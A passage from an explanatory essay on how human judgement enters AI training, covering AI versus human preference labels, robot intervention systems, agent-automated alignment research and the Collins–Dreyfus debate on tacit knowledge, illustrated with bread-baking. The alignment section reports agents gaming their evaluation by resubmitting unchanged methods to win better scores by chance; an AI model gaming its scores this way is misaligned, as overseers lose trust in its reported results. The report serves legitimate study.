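The first gain could easily be due to chance, because the sets of pairs differed in quality by up to 0.6 points. The annotators only made a choice in every case, so the experiment tested better-informed feedback, not richer feedback. They had to look up facts and have an AI model run any code, which suggests much of the improvement came from careful checking rather than tacit judgement.

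These results don't necessarily contradict those of Lee and colleagues. Liu and colleagues measured reward models, and the earlier study found that differences between reward models can disappear in the language models trained with them. The AI judges of 2025 may also have been too weak for the harder tests.

### Sending only some cases to people

Developers can use human annotators for some labels and AI for others. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to predict which mixture of human and AI labels will produce the best reward model. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find labels that are probably wrong.

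GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels. The researchers then calculate, for each pair:

score of the response GPT-4o chose − score of the response it rejected

A small or negative difference means that the label doesn't fit the general pattern, so it is more likely to be a mistake. The system reverses the labels that fit worst and sends some other doubtful ones to people to relabel. It gives the human labels extra weight, leaves out many doubtful pairs that nobody has checked, and trains a new reward model. It then repeats the process.

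On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations, the labels' agreement with people's choices rose from about 75% to 90% after people labelled 6% of the pairs. When the researchers repeated the process without human labels, agreement stayed at about 75%. They also trained a language model on each set of labels and measured how often it beat the original model.

| Labels | Conversations (HH-RLHF) | Summaries of Reddit posts |
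|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs sent to people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with doubtful pairs sent to people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The middle two rows use human labels for 6% of the conversations and 7% of the summaries. These labels were already in each dataset. For conversations, choosing the right pairs for human labelling was clearly more useful than choosing pairs at random, although another AI model judged the comparisons.

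Xu and colleagues think their method beat all-human labelling because it dropped noisy labels.

The main risk for tacit judgement is that the method looks for inconsistent labels, so it can miss consistent errors. If GPT-4o always rates a list of possible causes above the doctor's question about what worries the patient, its labels will be consistent and the system will never send them to her for review. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the confident labels (less than 0.1%) to catch major disagreements, but a hospital would probably need a larger sample.

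### Fewer corrections for robots

In robotics, the expensive part is the operator who watches the robot and takes over when it gets stuck, as in HIL-SERL. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, automated much of this job. Their system estimates how close the robot is to finishing, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates a risk from its last eight steps:

risk = (1 − current estimate) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − gain in the estimate i steps ago)

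The robot should gain about 0.005 per step. A single bad step has little effect, but several steps without progress raise the risk, and the system takes over. It searches a memory of earlier attempts for one with a similar difficulty, finds a more promising position that the robot reached later in that attempt, and steers the robot towards it. The operator handles whatever this doesn't solve.

In October 2026, the same group published a follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). They point out that a robot needs less help as it improves. Before training began, the first system learned when to help, and it didn't change after that. The new system learns during training when to let the robot try alone, when to guide it towards a successful demonstration, and when to hand control to a program that plans the steps of the task. It also regularly withdraws all help to test how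 well the robot manages.

Each study tested five tasks, three of which were roughly the same in both.

| System | Success, June | Steps under human control, June | Success, October | Steps under human control, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | – | – | 89.7% | 0.8% |

In June, UniIntervene's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than HIL-SERL's (8.6% in relative terms), and the human share of control was 57% lower. With 100 trials for each system, the difference in success could be due to chance, and it disappeared in October. The reduction in human control appeared both times.

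UniIntervene++ reduced the operator's work to almost nothing, but automated help and the operator together still controlled 56% of the training steps. On two tasks, the robot never succeeded when the researchers removed all help or just the planning program. In one task, that program reopened the gripper and tried again after the robot had closed it on nothing, a correction that a person might otherwise have shown it. Somebody also had to be available for emergencies, and the share of steps under human control doesn't count time spent watching.

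### Automating alignment research

AI agents can also take over some of the work of making other models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them for about half an hour each and shared the results. Their methods couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

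For each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The researchers combined the scores from three to five such tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the corresponding root. A method that achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would therefore score 0, rather than the 40% an ordinary average would give. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

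Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Some of the agents' advantage is luck, because if 150 equally good methods had scores that varied only through random noise, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above that method's true quality. But the agents' best methods also improved results for all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen, and mostly held up in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

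Measurable faults suit automation because agents can try many methods and quickly find which ones work. Automation is also safer for these faults because fixed tests decide the result, rather than a person who might miss an agent's mistake. Agents still cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance.

People still decided which faults mattered and chose the tests. The choice of tests was important because methods that agents developed using only one test did not carry over to others. Much alignment research has no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on less measurable problems could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. *TASTE* found that models are still poor judges of which safety projects are worthwhile.

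### What a person costs and when to pay for one

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that labelling a pair of summaries cost $0.06 with AI and $0.67 with a person. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, a researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200 and produced roughly one idea, while five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 and tested about 150 ideas. The $960 excludes the cost of the computers that ran the experiments. The $0.67 is for labels from general annotation services, not from doctors.

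A low price doesn't settle whether a person is worth paying for. Human effort adds something when the person knows something relevant that neither the model nor the test of success already contains. For a single label, the extra cost is worthwhile if:

(chance the person is right − chance the AI is right) × value of a right label > extra cost

Suppose a person judges difficult pairs correctly 90% of the time and an AI judge 50%. If the human label costs $0.61 more, it is worth buying when a correct label is worth more than about $1.53. On easy pairs, where both are right 95% of the time, the human label is never worth the extra money. This is why Xu and colleagues could do without most human labels.

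The rule fits Go, where winning is the whole aim and human games proved unnecessary. It also fits R1, which needed demonstrations for readability but not for maths. Robots are a harder case. A camera can detect whether a ring is in the right place, so the test of success is complete, yet a robot without help never succeeded. Knowing how to reach success therefore also counts as relevant knowledge, though it becomes less valuable as the robot learns. On the ring task, the automated helpers' share of control fell from 64% to 9% during training.

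The rule's weakness is that developers often can't tell in advance what a model has already learned. Few people would have predicted in 2023 that AI labels would do as well as human ones for summaries. Developers can check by having the expert and the AI judge separately label the same random sample, then comparing the labels. If the differences matter to patients, the doctor should label or rewrite more cases of that kind. For the man with the cough, she might agree with the AI about which drugs to mention but disagree about nearly every opening sentence, in which case the hospital should pay her to write openings.

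## Does the AI system acquire the judgement itself or only its results?

A system that has acquired only the results of an expert's judgement can match her decisions in every test and still fail when something changes. It can repeat what she did in familiar cases, but someone else has to notice when those results no longer fit. Scholars were debating this distinction, with a kitchen appliance as one of their main examples, long before language models existed.

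### The baker's twist

In the 1980s, the Japanese company Matsushita Electric tried to develop a home bread machine. The prototypes made poor bread, and a master baker couldn't tell the team what they needed to know, so one of the developers became his apprentice. She noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it, and the team built a machine that did the same. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made the story famous in their 1995 book *The Knowledge-Creating Company*.

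In their account, the developer acquired the baker's tacit knowledge by working beside him, and the team then put it into a form that engineers could use. The management magazine *strategy+business* described this as transferring the knowledge in the baker's hands to the kneading mechanism. But according to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Nonaka and Georg von Krogh later wrote that some embodied knowledge cannot be represented at all.

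Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the story by baking bread with and without a machine and analysing what people did each time. They distinguished between two types of action. A person can reproduce a mimeomorphic action, such as a salute, by repeating the same movements. A polimorphic action, such as a greeting, requires different movements in different company, and the wrong ones may come across as a joke or an insult.

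Collins and Ribeiro concluded that the bread machine copies only a few of the baker's mimeomorphic actions and that people supply the rest. Somebody has to buy suitable flour, measure it, notice that a loaf has sunk and decide whether the family will eat it anyway. A master baker doesn't need this help. They called the machine a "social prosthesis" because, like an artificial leg, it relies on what surrounds it to make up for what it can't do.

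The twist may not even have solved the problem. Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, notes that Nonaka and Takeuchi describe the problem sometimes as the taste of the bread and sometimes as the kneading. Taste depends on the ingredients, the rising and the baking, but not on the kneading, so some other change during the machine's long development may have fixed the taste. The team also experimented a great deal, and Nonaka and Takeuchi's book doesn't report how much this contributed. Gourlay thinks the engineers designed a new way to make bread that suited a machine, much as people learned to fly by changing the problem instead of copying birds.

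Collins and Ribeiro seem right that the machine did not acquire the baker's judgement. But its dependence on other people can't be the whole reason, because experts depend on other people too. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reports that Collins regards individuals as parasites on the knowledge of their society. A more useful difference is who adjusts when something goes wrong. If the flour is unusually dry, the baker changes what he does, whereas the machine's owner has to change what the machine does.

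The developers also did all the learning themselves and then designed a mechanism for the machine. Suppose a company now trains a robot baker, equipped with touch sensors and a language model, on a master baker's demonstrations and corrections. This robot can vary its kneading, so it could in principle acquire some of the judgement the original machine lacked.

### A body or a society?

Hubert Dreyfus would have doubted this if the robot worked from rules. He argued that an expert such as a baker picks out what matters in a situation with trained hands and eyes, rather than collecting separate facts and then working out which are relevant. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* summarises Dreyfus's view as a continuous coupling between body and world. The baker presses the dough, feels it give, and presses differently, which changes the dough again. Fixed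 rules can't capture this loop, and a system with no body isn't part of it.

Dreyfus applied a similar argument to chess. He thought that grandmasters see the board as a whole, while programs have to calculate a rapidly growing tree of possible moves, and he wrongly predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, explains that programs needed to look only a little further ahead than they already could and to estimate the strength of each position. Programs therefore got the grandmaster's results by a different method, which was enough for chess because its rules are fixed, but what counts as a good loaf of bread depends on who is eating it.

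For Collins, this dependence on other people is the main obstacle. He thinks that engineers could in principle mechanise bodily skill, but that people gain collective knowledge by living in a society. He compares a person to a thermometer, which takes its reading from the liquid around it. Children learn a language and a sense of right and wrong from their families before they learn anything specialised. Language models have no such upbringing. People try to socialise them afterwards instead, and Collins would describe much of annotators' work this way.

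He doesn't rule out machines ever having collective knowledge. He suggests that language models might acquire the equivalent of an upbringing if they could understand speech and recognise objects well enough. He also warns that the machines may end up socialising us, much like what happened when annotators adopted GPT-4's labels.

The title of Collins's 1996 review of Dreyfus, *Embedded or Embodied*, sums up their disagreement. Collins believes that language carries so much of a group's practice that a woman who has never touched dough, but has spent years talking with bakers, could pass for a baker in conversation. Dreyfus's argument suggests that she would eventually say something that showed she had never baked. Collins could accept that a robot that kneads superbly has the baker's bodily skill, but if it had never dealt with a customer, he would expect it to misjudge which odd-looking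 loaves people will still buy.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example of knowledge that people pass on mainly by talking. Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked their standard method and asked whether they would follow it up. One called it professionally done, but they all ignored it. They hadn't heard of the author or the journal, and something about the style seemed wrong. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such choices largely through conversations in closed groups, which language models cannot or do not currently access.

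If models merely lack access to what bakers say in their kitchens, developers could record those conversations and train on them, which would be a form of human-in-the-loop data creation. Only the stronger claim, that a recording can't replace taking part, would rule out this approach.

Collins and Thorne also discuss an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between doors. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, but language models were solving it about a year later. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to people writing about the puzzle or correcting the models by hand, not to better reasoning. They then invented another version, on which people and models gave starkly different answers, and predicted that models would soon catch up on that too. Their explanation is hard to refute because it fits both failure and success. A fairer test would use a new, unpublished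 puzzle each time.

### What language conveys about the body

If Collins is right about language, a model trained on enough text should know a lot about bodily experience without having any. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) tested this by having four language models rate about 4,400 words in the same way that thousands of people had. Some ratings were about general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others were about how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body.

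The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The table shows how many comparisons gave no evidence that the model did worse.

| Ratings | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Agreement was weaker for the senses and weakest for movement. This may be because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because understanding movement depends more on having a body.

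Two of the models, GPT-4 and Gemini, were trained on images as well as text. Xu and colleagues compared each with an earlier text-only model from the same company and found that the newer model had improved most on the ratings closely related to vision. How closely a rating was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across ratings, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's. Touch was among the ratings closely related to vision, so a model may learn something about how dough feels from pictures of it.

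Images probably helped, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. Gemini was trained on images and still fell short of people on every sense and every kind of movement. These models date from 2023, so current ones may do better. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how much the other senses, such as taste and smell, add to people's concepts beyond what language and vision provide.

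People's ratings can fill much of this gap. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 words, then tested on 1,572 other words whether the model and people treated the same words as similar. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 in English, so the model hadn't just memorised words. The model's taste ratings improved less (their correlation with people's rose from 0.36 to 0.56), perhaps because most words have nothing to do with taste and were rated close to zero.

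However, fine-tuning the model on multiple-choice questions about perception barely improved its ratings, so what it learned seems to have depended heavily on the form of the task. Ratings also capture only what people can state. Someone who has never baked could rate "dough" highly for touch and hand movements, and so could a model that couldn't control a robot's hands. These studies therefore show how well models reproduce what people report about their bodies, which is much less than being able to perform a physical skill such as kneading.

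### One mechanism behind many answers

A model that can't knead dough may still have knowledge about bread. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies's definition falls between explicit rules, which a programmer can read in an expert system's code, and mere conformity, where a system's answers fit a rule regardless of what produces them. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains no readable copy of the rule but something inside it plays the role that a written rule would play in producing its answers.

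Suppose a language model answers questions as if it knew that dough left to rise for too long collapses in the oven. This apparent knowledge must meet three conditions to count as tacit knowledge.

The first, semantic description, is that the model's inputs and outputs stand for something. Questions and answers about dough clearly do.

The main condition is causal systematicity, which means that a single mechanism is involved in all the answers that depend on the same fact, such as answers about dough left out overnight and about why the top of a loaf fell in. A model that had memorised each answer separately could give identical replies. Researchers can tell the two models apart by altering the mechanism behind one answer, which should change all the related answers in the first model but only that answer in the second.

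A system has syntactic structure if inputs with the same meaning share a physical feature that sets off the right mechanism. Davies thought neural networks lacked this structure, because a word such as "coffee" produces slightly different activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding argues that the activity only needs to be similar. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists, which helps the model process them in the same way.

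Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They edited its stored facts, for example to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model usually gave the new answer even when the question was reworded, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. This is roughly what causal systematicity predicts. But the edits sometimes failed to spread or changed unrelated answers. Other researchers also found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not reveal where a model stores a fact. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, which seems fair.

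The argument leaves out practical skill, since all its examples are facts that people can easily state. Davies used "tacit" to describe how a network holds a rule, while Polanyi used it for what a person can't put into words. A model might have a single mechanism for the fact that bakers twist dough, yet knead no better than Ryle's chess player played chess.

Davies's conditions could be extended to skill, though Budding doesn't attempt this. A robot's touch-sensor readings represent properties such as the stickiness of dough. Engineers could alter the robot's internal estimate of stickiness and see whether its grip, speed and the amount of flour it adds all change together. If all three did, the robot would have a general response to sticky dough instead of a collection of copied movements, though that response might still be bad.

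### Could anyone write the skill down?

Even if the robot had such a mechanism, people might not be able to turn it into a readable rule. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (March 2026) argues that real expertise cannot, even in principle, be turned into one. Its example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on his last cut. Kneading is similar, since each push changes the dough for the next.

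The paper also offers a proof that people can't describe a language model completely in readable rules. The argument is that such rules would amount to an expert system, and expert systems are weaker than language models. But history shows this weakness only in the expert systems people managed to build, not in every possible set of rules.

Nor does it follow that people can't write something down because its parts depend on each other. In an invented example, suppose the best kneading time and the best amount of water, as a percentage of the flour's weight, each depend on the other:

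minutes of kneading = 10 + 0.5 × (water − 60)

water = 60 + 0.4 × (minutes of kneading − 5)

Both are true only when the dough has 62.5% water and the baker kneads it for 11.25 minutes. Real dough is far more complicated, but the example shows that mutual dependence isn't a barrier in itself.

IF–THEN rules can't match a smooth curve exactly, but they can come close. If the right kneading time falls steadily from 20 minutes to 10 as the kitchen gets warmer, ten rules can keep the error within half a minute. Adding more conditions soon pushes the number of rules into the millions. As long as small errors are harmless, the obstacle is therefore the number of rules, which is the explanation the paper rejects. Which explanation is right makes little practical difference, since nobody could write or use a book of millions of rules.

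None of this would stop a system from learning the skill from examples, and the paper doesn't suggest otherwise. It compares training a model to an apprenticeship, in which the apprentice watches, tries, and hears from the master what was wrong. It attributes the real breakthroughs in robotics to imitation and trial and error. A neural network doesn't need a separate rule for every combination of conditions, because each example affects what it does in similar cases. If the paper is right, it strengthens the case for learning from demonstrations and corrections rather than from interviews.

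### Tests that could separate the positions

If nobody can read the robot's skill as a set of rules, the best way to find out what the robot has acquired is to test it under different circumstances.

| Change | If the robot has only copied results | If it has acquired the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| It gets rye flour after training only on wheat | It kneads as it would for wheat | It adjusts as the dough responds |
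| Somebody adds the water twice | It carries on as usual | It rescues the dough or starts again |
| Customers begin to prefer a darker crust | It keeps baking pale loaves | It bakes darker ones without an instruction |
| A theatre orders a burnt loaf for a play | It bakes a normal loaf | It burns that loaf and no others |

A human apprentice should take the same tests, because people also make mistakes with unfamiliar flour. If she needs five batches to get rye right and the robot needs six, its skill has carried over about as well as hers. If the robot needs as much practice with rye as it did with wheat, it probably learned a set of movements rather than the judgement.

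Doubling the water tests whether the robot can recover from an error that nobody demonstrated. Robots have learned to pick up a part again after losing their grip, but on a task they had practised. Testers should invent new accidents and keep them secret, since a language model's training data may describe the common ones. They could also run the test with the touch sensors switched off. If Dreyfus is right, the robot would then do much worse, even if its training data included every book on baking.

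Changes in taste are a better test of Collins's position. The company could place three identical robots in the same town. One would get a weekly note from the master baker on what to change, another would see only sales figures, and the third would talk to customers. If only the first robot kept up, the baker would still be supplying the collective knowledge. If the third started baking darker loaves before the change showed up in sales, as a well-connected baker might, that would be good evidence that a machine can pick up such knowledge by taking part in a community. The burnt loaf tests whether a robot knows when it is acceptable to break a rule, which Collins also considers typical of social understanding.

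Researchers could test Collins's view against Dreyfus's with what Collins calls an Imitation Game. Bakers would question a practising baker and a language model trained on bakers' writing and recorded conversations about dough, without knowing which was which. If they couldn't tell the two apart, Collins would be right that language can convey much of a practice. The researchers could then have the model knead dough with robot arms. If it talked like a baker but kneaded badly, it would have acquired the judgement that bakers express in conversation but not the part that depends on their hands.

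In all these tests, researchers should list everything people do to help the robot, as Collins and Ribeiro did for the home machine. A robot might handle rye only because an assistant had quietly adjusted the recipe. The researchers could then withdraw the helpers one at a time and see when the bread gets worse.
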